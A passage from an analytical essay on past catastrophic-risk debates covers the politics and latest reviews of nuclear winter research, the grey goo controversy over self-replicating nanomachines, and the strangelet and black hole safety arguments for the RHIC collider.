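Critics accused the nuclear winter scientists from the start of working towards disarmament, and they could point to Sagan's own articles. He described the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, almost two months before the paper appeared in *Science*, and a professionally publicized conference followed. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) quotes one of the publicists, who thought that reporters back from the American invasion of Grenada had needed something else to write about. In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan (1983) called it an "apparently inescapable conclusion" that the nuclear powers must cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe at 500 to 2,000 warheads, though nobody knew nearly enough about fires to be that precise.

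The revival of nuclear winter research has also had ties to disarmament advocacy. Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons paid for one study of a regional war, and several of the papers end with a call to abolish nuclear weapons. The Soviet government declared nuclear winter proven and used it to argue for its own arms control proposals, but one expert told Congress in 1984 that there was no public sign the theory had changed Soviet military doctrine.

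The US government also had interests in the debate. The Pentagon's 1985 report to Congress concluded that the possible climatic effects strengthened the case for existing policy, and President Reagan cited nuclear winter in support of his missile defence programme. Scouras and colleagues observe that some officials found it convenient to emphasise the uncertainties because they did not want the obvious remedies. The study that found no nuclear winter came from a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons and was funded by the agency that maintains them. Ossoff (2016) describes how disarmament campaigners and supporters of deterrence have each interpreted the same studies to support their own case, while the French and Russian governments called the studies unhelpful or inconclusive.

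Findings on nuclear winter have followed researchers' employers only loosely, which counts against motive as the explanation. In the 1980s MacCracken, working at Livermore, wrote in *The Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* that smoke could cool continental interiors by tens of degrees. Schneider, who thought the danger serious and said so publicly, did more than any weapons scientist to lower the first forecast. In 2020 another weapons laboratory found more cooling than Los Alamos had. Motive more plausibly affects which case a group studies. Researchers who want disarmament have tended to model strikes on the centres of crowded cities, while Los Alamos began with a suburb. Either choice can be honest, but it determines much of the result.

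### The latest reviews

Congress ordered a new assessment in 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. It neither endorsed nor rejected nuclear winter, but found that uncertainty was greatest about the fires and what they emit, and about how food systems and societies would respond.

Nobody has good maps of what could burn in modern cities, and the fires of the Second World War may be a poor guide to how cities of concrete and plastic would burn. Researchers also don't know how rubble burns, or whether firefighters could do anything useful. The committee called the removal of soot by rain "a major unknown", and SCOPE had said much the same forty years earlier. Climate modelling is less uncertain, although predictions for the ocean still depend on a single model.

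The committee also criticized the war scenarios that researchers choose to model. Some earlier studies assumed that a country would fire its entire arsenal, but the committee thought it more likely that a country would fire about half. It proposed four cases for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads and a mixture of urban and other targets. It wanted different groups to run their models on identical inputs, as climate scientists routinely do, so that they could find the cause of disagreements like the one between Los Alamos and Robock. Its remit excluded radioactive fallout, so answering all its questions would still not give the full toll of a war.

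The United Nations is conducting its first study of this kind since 1988. The General Assembly set up an independent panel in December 2024. According to UNA-UK, 144 countries voted in favour, and Britain, France and Russia voted against. The panel's 21 members are to cover climate, radiation, health, farming and the economy, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. They include Manvendra Dubey, an atmospheric scientist at Los Alamos, and Masao Tomonaga, a physician who survived the bombing of Nagasaki.

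Tomonaga told reporters at the launch that the panel hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", as Nation Thailand reported. That goes beyond any published forecast. Even Xia's worst case leaves roughly a billion people alive, and the panel had not yet begun to weigh the evidence. Its chair, the physicist Ana María Cetto, has spoken more cautiously. At a UN side event in April 2026, she described the panel's task and the advances in modelling since the last study. Pugwash, an organization of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, helped organize the event. The panel held a session in Geneva in September 2026 and was still working when Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) came out in November. Unless somebody measures how city fires burn and how much of their soot rain washes out before the panel reports in 2027, it will have to judge between largely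 the same studies that the National Academies could not reconcile.

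## Grey goo and self-replicating machines

The machine that would cause grey goo has never existed, so nobody has had anything to measure, whereas researchers on nuclear winter could at least measure the smoke from real fires. Experts argued about a design that existed only on paper and changed during the debate.

*Molecular manufacturing* is the idea of building things by mechanically moving molecules to exact positions, so that each one bonds where the designer wants it. Chemists normally mix enormous numbers of molecules and let them collide at random. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed a molecular manufacturing device called an *assembler*, smaller than a living cell, with an arm about a hundred atoms long. It would follow instructions coded on a molecular tape. With the right tape, materials and energy, an assembler could build another assembler, so one machine could become billions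 at little cost. Drexler also warned that if such machines could survive in the open and feed on plants and animals, they might turn the whole biosphere into copies of themselves. Enthusiasts called this the grey goo problem, though the machines would not have to be grey or gooey.

### Thirty-six doublings

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint the calculation that made the danger vivid. Drexler estimated that a complete replicator, with its arms, tape reader and simple computer, would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and he rounded this up to a billion to be safe. He assumed that it could place a million atoms per second, because fast enzymes process molecules at nearly that rate. It would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings:

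$$2^{36}=68{,}719{,}476{,}736$$

Sixty-eight billion self-replicating machines, each made of a billion carbon atoms, would together weigh less than a mosquito, since each would weigh only about $2\times10^{-17}$ kilograms. Their total mass would become alarming only later, as they kept replicating.

| Time | Doublings | Total mass of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | about 1.4 milligrams |
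| 18 hours | 66 | more than a tonne |
| 30 hours | 108 | more than all living things |
| 38 hours | 138 | more than the Earth |

Drexler did not expect replication to continue as far as the last rows. His replicator floated in a bottle of prepared chemicals, which he noted would run out long before then. Bacteria divide about as fast as his replicator under good conditions, but they run out of food before they can outweigh the Earth.

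Unlike the machine in the calculation, one that could copy itself outside the bottle would have to break down wood, skin and soil into usable parts. The equipment for this would add atoms and slow the copying. Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, observes that even a bacterium depends on the food web around it. He suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows very slowly.

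The copying time is uncertain too. Hall (1999), in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, analyzed a simple replicator that needed $10^{11}$ steps to reproduce, a hundred times as many as Drexler had allowed. At a million steps per second, copying would take about 28 hours, so there would still be one machine after ten hours.

### Joy's alarm

For more than a decade the fear stayed mostly among people who followed nanotechnology. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought it to a wide public in April 2000. His *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) grouped nanotechnology with robotics and genetic engineering because the products of all three might copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb explodes only once, "but one bot can become many". He warned that grey goo could result from "a simple laboratory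 accident" and called for *relinquishment*, or giving up research that was too dangerous to pursue. Joy's standing in the industry was part of the news, and Markoff (2000) introduced him to newspaper readers as an "unlikely prophet".

Joy had changed his mind twice. He had raised the ethics of nanotechnology at a conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that it might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999, another physicist told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit parts, had become practical. Joy went back to Drexler's book and concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years".

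The evidence for that was slight, since a molecule that works as a switch doesn't gather materials, move about or build anything. Joy's twenty years ended in 2020, and no assembler had been built. His best-known critic, Kurzweil (2000), did not dispute the danger. In *Promise and Peril*, he thought that the technologies were inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and oversight to relinquishment.

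### What Freitas added to the exponential

Fourteen years after Drexler's book, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas published the first systematic study of how fast grey goo could spread. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) started with a more frightening machine than Drexler's, made of 70 million atoms and able to copy itself in 100 seconds. With unchecked exponential growth, it could consume the biosphere in about three hours. He then examined what would slow it down.

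Distance was the easiest limit to overcome. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need about 23 days to reach the far side of the Earth. Releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that to about half an hour, but an accident in one laboratory would release them at only one site.

Raw material was a stronger limit. The machines in Freitas's analysis consist largely of diamond-like carbon, and carbon makes up only about 23% of living matter by weight. Other elements are scarcer still, and a shortage of sulphur alone might make copying up to 41 times slower. Rock contains plenty of other building materials but almost no usable energy. Living things supply both carbon and energy, though perhaps not enough energy. The carbon for a kilogram of machine would come from a little over four kilograms of living matter, which would yield about 80 megajoules if it burned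 like wood. Freitas expected construction to use 100 megajoules.

He gave most attention to waste heat. He put the mass of all living things at about $5\times10^{15}$ kilograms, so converting it at 100 megajoules per kilogram would release $5\times10^{23}$ joules. If the Earth's surface were 4°C warmer, it would radiate roughly $10^{16}$ watts more than it does now. To keep the warming to 4°C, the machines would therefore have to spread the work over

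$$\frac{5\times10^{23}\ \mathrm{J}}{10^{16}\ \mathrm{W}}=5\times10^{7}\ \mathrm{s}$$

or about 19 months, and Freitas's own figure is 20. Faster machines would heat the planet more and give themselves away sooner. If they ran hot enough, they would boil or burn their own food. Even the 100-second replicator would reach a heat limit when it had converted about a thousandth of a percent of the biosphere, and if the Earth were not to get hotter than 27°C on average, the last 17 doublings would take about seven months.

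The 20-month estimate depends on two assumptions that lengthen it. The first is that all living matter is building material, although only its carbon is much use. Counting the carbon alone would reduce the heat to about a quarter and the time to less than five months. The second is that the machines are inefficient, which is built into the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might waste only a thousandth as much, and Freitas calculated that the final doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water around the machines. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and he thought a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would be especially wasteful. Still, an argument meant to cover every possible machine would have assumed the efficient one. Freitas showed that grey goo would be slow or conspicuous if it were built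 with foreseeable chemistry, but he did not show this for all grey goo.

Freitas's reassurance also depended on monitoring the air. He imagined "gray dust", airborne machines that would replicate using sunlight and carbon dioxide from the air. If they were already spread around the world, they could blot out the Sun in two days, with only three and a half hours between the first 1% of dimming and darkness. He argued that better dust monitors could raise the alarm much earlier and that defensive nanorobots could then sweep the air with tiny nets, but neither the monitors nor the nanorobots existed. He was more definite about accidents, arguing that machines able to consume the biosphere would be so hard to design that they were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident".

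### Smalley's objection

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought all this effort was wasted because assemblers could not exist. He had raised two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. To control a reaction atom by atom, an assembler would need many "fingers" in a space about a nanometre wide, but the fingers would also be made of atoms and would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

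*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the exchange of letters that followed. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together at chosen positions, and each molecule's atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and *ribosomes*, the structures that build proteins in cells, also work without fingers.

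Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes. An assembler that used something like an enzyme would need water, he argued, and so could not make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. If it worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler answered that he meant neither. His factories would use conveyors and positioning devices instead of liquid, and careful positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley granted that pushing two molecules together causes a reaction, but objected that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He expected that very few reactions could be made reliable this way.

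Smalley was right that Drexler had calculations and simulations but no working device. However, Smalley's fingers argument failed against the design Drexler defended, and an absence of known reactions doesn't prove that none exist. Self-copying molecular machinery is possible, since every bacterium is an example. At most, Smalley's objection counts against dry machines made of hard materials, which is what most people pictured when they imagined grey goo.

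Each man also had a stake in the argument. Smalley campaigned for public funding of nanotechnology and feared that frightening stories would threaten it. In his last letter he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler was defending his life's work, and he wanted the government to pay for a programme to develop it.

Richard Jones, a physicist who worked on soft materials, offered a better reason for doubt in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004). Very small machines would work under conditions that ordinary engineers never meet. Water would act like a thick liquid, colliding molecules would constantly shake the machines' parts, and surfaces would stick together. Living cells evolved under these conditions for billions of years and exploit them. Jones thought Drexler's approach broke no law of physics but was the least likely to succeed. Grey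 goo would require engineers to outdo evolution, which he considered unrealistic for at least 20 years.

Jones admitted that evolution does not always find the best solution. A new organism also need not be better than all others to do great damage. But his argument rightly places the burden of proof on those who think a runaway replicator is possible. Such a machine would have to compete with bacteria outdoors, where they are very good at surviving, and nobody has described in detail one that could.

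### The Royal Society's inquiry

The subject became political in Britain in 2003, when remarks by Prince Charles led to headlines about nanorobots turning the planet into goo, according to Physics World. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants at an early workshop thought self-replicating nanorobots "likely to be physically impossible".

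The final report, published in July 2004, was more careful. It found no evidence that anyone would develop mechanical self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and its recommendations focused on the possible toxicity of nanoparticles, which companies were already selling. This was a sensible judgment about what regulators should do first, but it was based on the lack of any working design or serious development programme, so it gave little indication of what engineers might manage in a century.

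### Factories instead of swarms

By then Drexler had abandoned the free-floating assembler. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) described a factory small enough to stand on a desk. Tiny fixed machines would join molecules into small blocks, and larger machines would join these into bigger blocks, up to the finished product. Engineers call this *convergent assembly*. According to Drexler, as reported by Freitas and Merkle, ten levels would be enough to get from molecules to a car if every piece consisted of a thousand smaller ones.

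In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology addressed grey goo in a paper called "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". They argued that a free-living replicator would need several abilities in one tiny package. Freitas and Merkle quote a list of five from Phoenix's organization: moving about, protecting itself with a shell, carrying its own instructions and computer, digesting raw chemicals, and building. A machine in a factory needs only the ability to build, because the factory supplies its power, instructions and purified materials. An arm taken out of the factory would be as inert as an unplugged light bulb. The factory would also be simpler and more efficient, so nobody who wanted to manufacture things would have a reason to build the free-living version.

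A factory of this kind cannot turn into grey goo through a fault, but somebody could still build a runaway replicator on purpose. Phoenix, quoted in *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), called it the product of "a deliberate and difficult engineering process, not an accident". He and Drexler wanted governments to prohibit such machines. According to the abstract, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), they thought ordinary weapons were a greater danger, because these would be easier to make and attract more money.

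The plan still involved copying, as the word "exponential" in Phoenix and Drexler's title suggests. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, described a factory that could build a copy of itself. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* says this would take one hour. At that rate, one factory could become nearly 17 million in a day if people kept supplying power and purified chemicals. People could stop the growth by cutting off those supplies. But a government that controlled them could multiply its weapons factories almost as fast as it liked, which is why Phoenix and Drexler worried about an arms race.

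The 2004 revision therefore changed the expected design, which shifted the expected cause of catastrophe from accident to misuse, but it did not show that replicators were impossible. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, wrote that month that runaway replication "is not forbidden by physical law" and that the scenario was an "obsolete distraction". Many readers noticed only the second claim. The University of Toronto Magazine, for example, reported that Drexler had dismissed grey goo as a myth and called it "near-impossible". Drexler's regrets were about presentation. He would have chosen a less catchy name and described desktop factories sooner.

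### Had insiders dropped the accident by 1988?

The public retraction came 18 years after the warning, but some insiders date their change of mind much earlier. Lewis (2009), comparing nanotechnology with recombinant DNA, wrote that the accident scenario was "almost immediately (1988) recognized to be a red herring", citing a dialogue on the dangers that Drexler published in 1988. The dialogue is evidence of Drexler's own thinking, but it cannot show what the whole community believed.

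The other dated evidence suggests a slower change. Drexler wrote in 2004 that researchers had begun discarding small self-replicating systems "more than a decade ago", which fits 1992, when *Nanosystems* was published, better than 1988. In February 1999 he, Ralph Merkle and others met in Monterey, California, for the workshop that produced the first safety guidelines of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded. Freitas and Merkle attribute those guidelines to concern about runaway replicators. In 2000 Freitas still thought the subject needed a full analysis. But in November 2001 Phoenix wrote in a Slashdot comment that grey goo was not "all that important" to the institute, citing the 1992 factory design as the reason.

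This evidence doesn't entirely refute Lewis, because people can write rules against a machine without expecting anyone to build it by mistake. Drexler may well have stopped believing by 1988 that grey goo could arise purely by accident, but there is little evidence that insiders in general had. The argument that finally persuaded them, that factories would work better than swarms, came in 1992. Outsiders learned of the change even later. Joy was working from the 1986 book in 2000, and even the publisher's 2004 press release described the factory argument as "contrary to previous understanding".

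### Closed without an experiment

After 2004 most scientists stopped discussing grey goo as a practical danger. In a 2005 lecture, Alec Broers, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, called runaway nanorobots "speculative and unproven" (BBC News, *Lecture sings praises of nanotech*, 2005). Those who still took molecular manufacturing seriously worried more about deliberate misuse than about accidents. In a 2008 survey at Oxford, the median participant thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to cause human extinction. Drexler kept to the factory design, but in *Radical Abundance* (2013) he presented it as "atomically precise manufacturing", partly to escape the associations of the word "nanotechnology".

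As of late 2026, nobody has built an assembler or a molecular factory of the kind Drexler described. Physicists have been able to move single atoms with the tip of a microscope since 1989, but placing the billion atoms of his replicator at one atom per second would take 32 years. Chemists have made more progress by following biology, as Jones recommended. They fold DNA into intricate shapes and build molecules that move like simple machines, but these devices depend on liquids and ingredients that a laboratory supplies, and none can copy itself in the wild. Among artificial replicators, biologists now worry most about mirror life, which would be a living cell.

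Experts lost interest in grey goo because the only people trying to design a replicator had found that factories would do its job better. There was no replicator to test, and nobody found a physical limit that ruled out grey goo, as one had ruled out atmospheric ignition. Freitas's limits would slow the goo and make it visible but would not prevent it. As long as factories are easier to build than free-living replicators, there is good reason to expect no accident. This gives much less protection against somebody who wants a free-living replicator for its own sake, though for now nobody knows how to build one.

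## Black holes and strangelets from particle colliders

A collider drives two beams of particles into each other at almost the speed of light, and physicists study the debris. Similar collisions have happened in nature for billions of years, as *cosmic rays*, fast particles from space, strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars. Some cosmic rays have more energy than any machine can supply. Physicists who wondered whether a collider was safe could therefore look at what had happened to the objects that cosmic rays hit. Much of the later argument was about how far that evidence could be trusted.

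They considered three ways in which a collision might destroy the Earth. It might pack enough energy into a small enough space to make a black hole, which would swallow the matter around it. It might make a strangelet, a lump of matter rich in strange quarks (heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary atoms), which would convert the nuclei it touched into more of itself. Or it might set off *vacuum decay*. Physicists think that empty space can exist in different states, roughly as water can be liquid or ice, and that ours may not be the state with the lowest energy. If it isn't, a violent enough collision could create a bubble of the lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy far more than the Earth.

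Piet Hut and Martin Rees examined vacuum decay in 1983, when Brookhaven was proposing to build RHIC. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, summarize and update their argument. A bubble formed anywhere in our *past light cone*, the region from which light has had time to reach us, would already have destroyed us. Cosmic rays have produced about $10^{47}$ collisions there between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above. RHIC was to produce about $2\times10^{11}$ collisions in ten years, so the chance that it would cause vacuum decay is at most about

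$$\frac{2\times10^{11}}{10^{47}}=2\times10^{-36}$$

RHIC collides gold, which is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so the limit for gold is higher, at $2\times10^{-26}$. That is still tiny, but it relies on treating our existence as if it were an ordinary observation.

### A letter to *Scientific American*

Public alarm began sixteen years later. *Scientific American* published an article about RHIC in March 1999 and, according to its *The Safety of Strangelets*, was inundated with worried mail. In July it printed a letter from Walter Wagner, who feared that a small black hole could consume the planet within minutes. He had calculated that RHIC was too weak to make one, but he acknowledged that his calculations might be wrong and asked whether anybody was certain.

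Frank Wilczek replied that black holes at RHIC were not credible. He then raised the possibility of strangelets, which he compared to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact, but he dismissed that danger too. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Eric Johnson notes the irony that Wilczek seems to have started one fear while trying to calm another. Wagner was not reassured, and in his *Rebuttal to Letter in Scientific American* he blamed disasters such as the Titanic on the arrogance of experts. He also reported, however, that a miniature black hole should have a half-life of about $10^{-50}$ seconds.

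On 18 July the *Sunday Times* reported that Brookhaven had set up a committee to investigate whether the project could go disastrously wrong. *Physics World* described the laboratory as besieged by the media and the public. The laboratory's director, John Marburger, had appointed the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek to the committee. They finished by the end of September, when the collider was almost ready to start.

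### The Brookhaven safety case

The panel dealt with black holes in a few lines. For a mass $M$ squeezed into a radius $R$, they measured the strength of gravity by

$$k=\frac{2GM}{Rc^2}$$

where $G$ is Newton's gravitational constant and $c$ the speed of light. When $k$ reaches 1, light cannot escape and the object is a black hole. The panel assumed a mass equivalent to 10,000 billion electronvolts in a radius of $10^{-15}$ centimetres, which was deliberately generous, and reported a $k$ of $10^{-22}$. Their own inputs actually give about $3\times10^{-33}$, so they seem to have overstated gravity by a factor of tens of billions. The slip is harmless, because it makes black holes look easier to produce than they are. It does show that four eminent physicists could leave a large arithmetical error in the revised version of a safety report.

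Their choice of $G$ mattered more. They used the value that holds between everyday objects and assumed that gravity is just as weak at distances far smaller than anyone had measured.

Strangelets took up most of the report. Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. Two identical quarks can't occupy the same state, so when many are packed together, some must take high-energy states. Adding a third kind, the strange quark, makes more low-energy states available. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that strange matter, which contains all three kinds, might therefore be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Even then, nuclei would not convert on their own, because many of their quarks would have to change into strange quarks at once.

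The panel named four conditions for a dangerous strangelet and found each of them unlikely.

| Condition | Why the panel doubted it |
|---|---|
| Strange matter is stable in bulk | Searches have found none, and the forces between its quarks probably make it unstable |
| Very small lumps last long enough to do harm | Surface effects make small lumps less stable than large ones |
| A collision between heavy nuclei can make such a lump | The collision is far too hot |
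| The lump is negatively charged | Strange quarks are heavier than the others, so there should be slightly fewer of them, which leaves a positive charge |

The charge matters because nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel them, collect electrons and remain in the surrounding material like an unusual heavy atom. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that one with a charge of 6 would fuse with hydrogen at room temperature about $10^{-200{,}000}$ times a second. A negative strangelet would attract and absorb a nucleus, become positive, and then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract another nucleus. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) estimate that the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth when it reached about 0.3 billionths of a gram, and that the planet might end up as a ball some 100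 metres in radius. The Brookhaven panel knew of nothing that would certainly stop the growth, so their case depended on showing that the growth could not start.

Strangelets would be cold, loosely bound objects, and physicists have compared making one in a collision of gold nuclei to making an ice cube in a furnace. To put a number on this, the panel borrowed a model of how light nuclei form when particles stick together on their way out of a collision. In experiments at an older Brookhaven accelerator, the AGS, each added proton or neutron made a nucleus about 50 times rarer. Each unit of strangeness was thought to make it another five times rarer. A strangelet as heavy as 20 protons with a charge of −1 needs 22 strange quarks. Starting from a pair of particles, which forms in nearly every collision, the chance is

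$$0.02^{18}\times0.2^{22}\approx10^{-46}$$

per collision, or about $2\times10^{-35}$ over RHIC's planned ten years. The panel thought even this much too high, because the model assumes that the clump turns into strange matter without difficulty. But the rule came from ordinary nuclei, and nobody had a strangelet on which to check it.

### Evidence from the Moon

Evidence from the Moon seemed to need less theory. The Moon has no atmosphere and its soil contains iron, so iron nuclei in cosmic rays have been striking iron there for about five billion years. The panel estimated that about $10^{28}$ of these collisions had occurred at the AGS's energy or above. If one of them had left a dangerous strangelet at rest in the soil, the Moon would have turned into strange matter by now.

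However, a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would probably break up before it slowed down. The cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so the debris flies onward at high speed and collides with other nuclei. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so what they produce can emerge almost at rest. The panel allowed for this difference by cutting the lunar counts by a factor of a million, then compared what was left with RHIC's $2\times10^{11}$ collisions.

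| Lunar collisions counted | Total | After allowing for break-up | Limit on the chance of disaster at RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | $10^{28}$ | $10^{22}$ | $2\times10^{-11}$ |
| Gold on iron, AGS energy | $10^{23}$ | $10^{17}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | $2\times10^{22}$ | $2\times10^{16}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | $2\times10^{17}$ | $2\times10^{11}$ | 1 (no limit) |

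The bottom row comes closest to what RHIC does, and it provides no reassurance. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the top row because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and saw little difference between iron and gold. These assumptions are sensible, but they make the safety argument depend on theory again, which the evidence from the Moon was supposed to avoid.

The limits are also a little weaker than they appear. Each marks the point at which one dangerous strangelet would be expected over the Moon's history, and the Moon would still survive by chance about 37% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence would require tripling every figure.

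Dar and colleagues at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, made the harsher assumption that strangelets appear only at rest relative to the centre of the collision. Practically all strangelets produced by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would then be travelling at nearly the speed of light and would be smashed. The team therefore considered collisions in space, where cosmic rays occasionally meet head-on. A slow strangelet produced there would drift until a new star swept it up. The star would turn into strange matter and release at least as much energy as a supernova.

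If $p$ is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet, a star like the Sun would have collected about $10^{16}p$ of them. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae in a thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half. This puts $p$ below $10^{-19}$. At $2\times10^{10}$ collisions a year, the chance of disaster at RHIC would be below two in a billion a year.

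This argument also has a gap, which the Brookhaven panel discussed after corresponding with Wagner and Adrian Kent. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but far less than the millions of years a star takes to form. It would then decay harmlessly in space before any star collected it, but at RHIC it would have time to come to rest and start absorbing nuclei. If a strangelet with such a lifetime were also produced only at rest, neither the evidence from the stars nor the evidence from the Moon would rule it out. The panel called such combinations contrived but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

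### A small chance of killing everyone

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described several more ways the limits could fail, and made clear that none weakened the theoretical case against strangelets. In his later paper, he asked whether the limits would be low enough even if they were valid.

He multiplied these limits by the world's population, then about six billion. Dar's limit for ten years of running, $2\times10^{-8}$, allows an expected 120 deaths. The Brookhaven panel's weakest lunar limit, $10^{-5}$, allows 60,000. No government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders. People are normally at least as averse to a gamble as to a certain loss of the same average size, so a $2\times10^{-8}$ risk of killing everybody should be no more acceptable than 120 certain deaths.

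Kent also compared the limits with British policy on nuclear waste, which allows at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that would typically kill a handful of people. To meet the same standard for an accident that would kill the world's whole population, the risk would have to be well below $10^{-15}$ a year. If future generations count equally, and humanity might otherwise last a billion years, the limit falls to $10^{-22}$.

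Álvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN group, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the limit by the world's population was "absurd". His reaction has some merit, because the result, 120, is an upper limit rather than an estimate, but Kent had stressed that himself. Kent was right to object to the claim that the limits were reassuring without any help from theory. Dar and colleagues had written that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", but if the risk equalled their limit, the Earth would more likely than not be destroyed within that time.

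Some people at CERN and Brookhaven suggested an "asteroid test", under which a risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the yearly chance that an asteroid wipes us out, roughly one in a billion. Kent answered that a natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one, just as an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that everybody dies eventually.

The Brookhaven panel had made a mistake similar to Dar's. In their first version they wrote that his limit was 100 million times stricter than safety required, which implies that a near-certain disaster would just about count as safe. Kent later guessed that they had reasoned from the case where disaster at RHIC was almost certain. The Moon should then have received at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its survival would be practically impossible. But if the chance of disaster were one in 10,000,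 the expected number would be only one, and the Moon could easily have received none.

After Kent's criticism, they withdrew such claims, tightened each lunar limit tenfold and acknowledged the gaps. They also changed the order of their reasons. The 1999 version had excluded disaster by "existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both". The revised version relied on "well-established physical laws" and cited cosmic rays as further support. Its verdict was therefore only as reliable as the theory, and an error in the argument could undermine it.

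Few people outside physics would have heard about the change. According to Kent, the US government had authorized RHIC based partly on the original version, and as far as he knew, Brookhaven did not seek authorization again. In April 2003, the lab's website still directed readers to the uncorrected text.

### Why our own survival is weak evidence

The comparison with cosmic rays also suffered from a selection effect, since only survivors can look back. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, illustrate this with vacuum decay. If bubbles of vacuum decay sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years, nearly all planets would be gone, but any remaining observers would live on one of the exceptions and see billions of years without a catastrophe. This selection effect undermines the calculation by Hut and Rees, who counted collisions in our past light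 cone and noted that none had destroyed us. It may also weaken the evidence from the Moon's survival, since an exploding Moon could have killed us too.

Tegmark and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that does not depend on our own survival. For black holes and strangelets, they used other planets and very old stars, which could have been destroyed without killing us. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because a bubble of decayed vacuum would expand at the speed of light. Nobody could see it coming, so every region we can see must look intact.

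For vacuum decay they used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If $\tau$ is the average time between catastrophes in a region, the chance that the region is still intact at time $t$ is $e^{-t/\tau}$. Let $f(t)$ be the rate at which habitable planets form. The planets on which observers find themselves then have formation dates distributed as

$$f(t)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

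If catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. If the average time before a catastrophe, $\tau$, were 1.1 billion years or less, the chance of finding ourselves on a planet this young would be at most one in a thousand. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore concluded that such catastrophes happen no more than about once in a billion years. They took from the Brookhaven report that nature triggers any such event at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator would. Dividing by a thousand gave an upper limit of $10^{-12}$ a year on the risk from an accelerator.

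Kent disputed this too, objecting in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that a planet's formation date gives no information about dangers that act only on existing planets. A strangelet that passes through a region before its planets form does not harm them, so planets that form late have the same chance of surviving a given time as planets that form early. The objection is correct for strangelets, black holes and asteroids, but not for vacuum decay, because a bubble that consumed a region would also prevent planets from forming there later. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for spotting loopholes and used the formation date only for vacuum decay.

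His other objection is harder to answer. On the Brookhaven panel's more cautious assumptions about strangelets, natural collisions exceed RHIC's by a factor of only ten, which would raise the limit to $10^{-10}$ a year. Nobody had shown that those assumptions are extremely unlikely, as a limit of $10^{-12}$ would require. For vacuum decay, though, natural collisions outnumber RHIC's so heavily that the real limit must be far below $10^{-12}$. Tegmark and Bostrom dealt very well with the worst flaw in the argument from survival, but their single figure for all three dangers is less secure.

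### Black holes become possible

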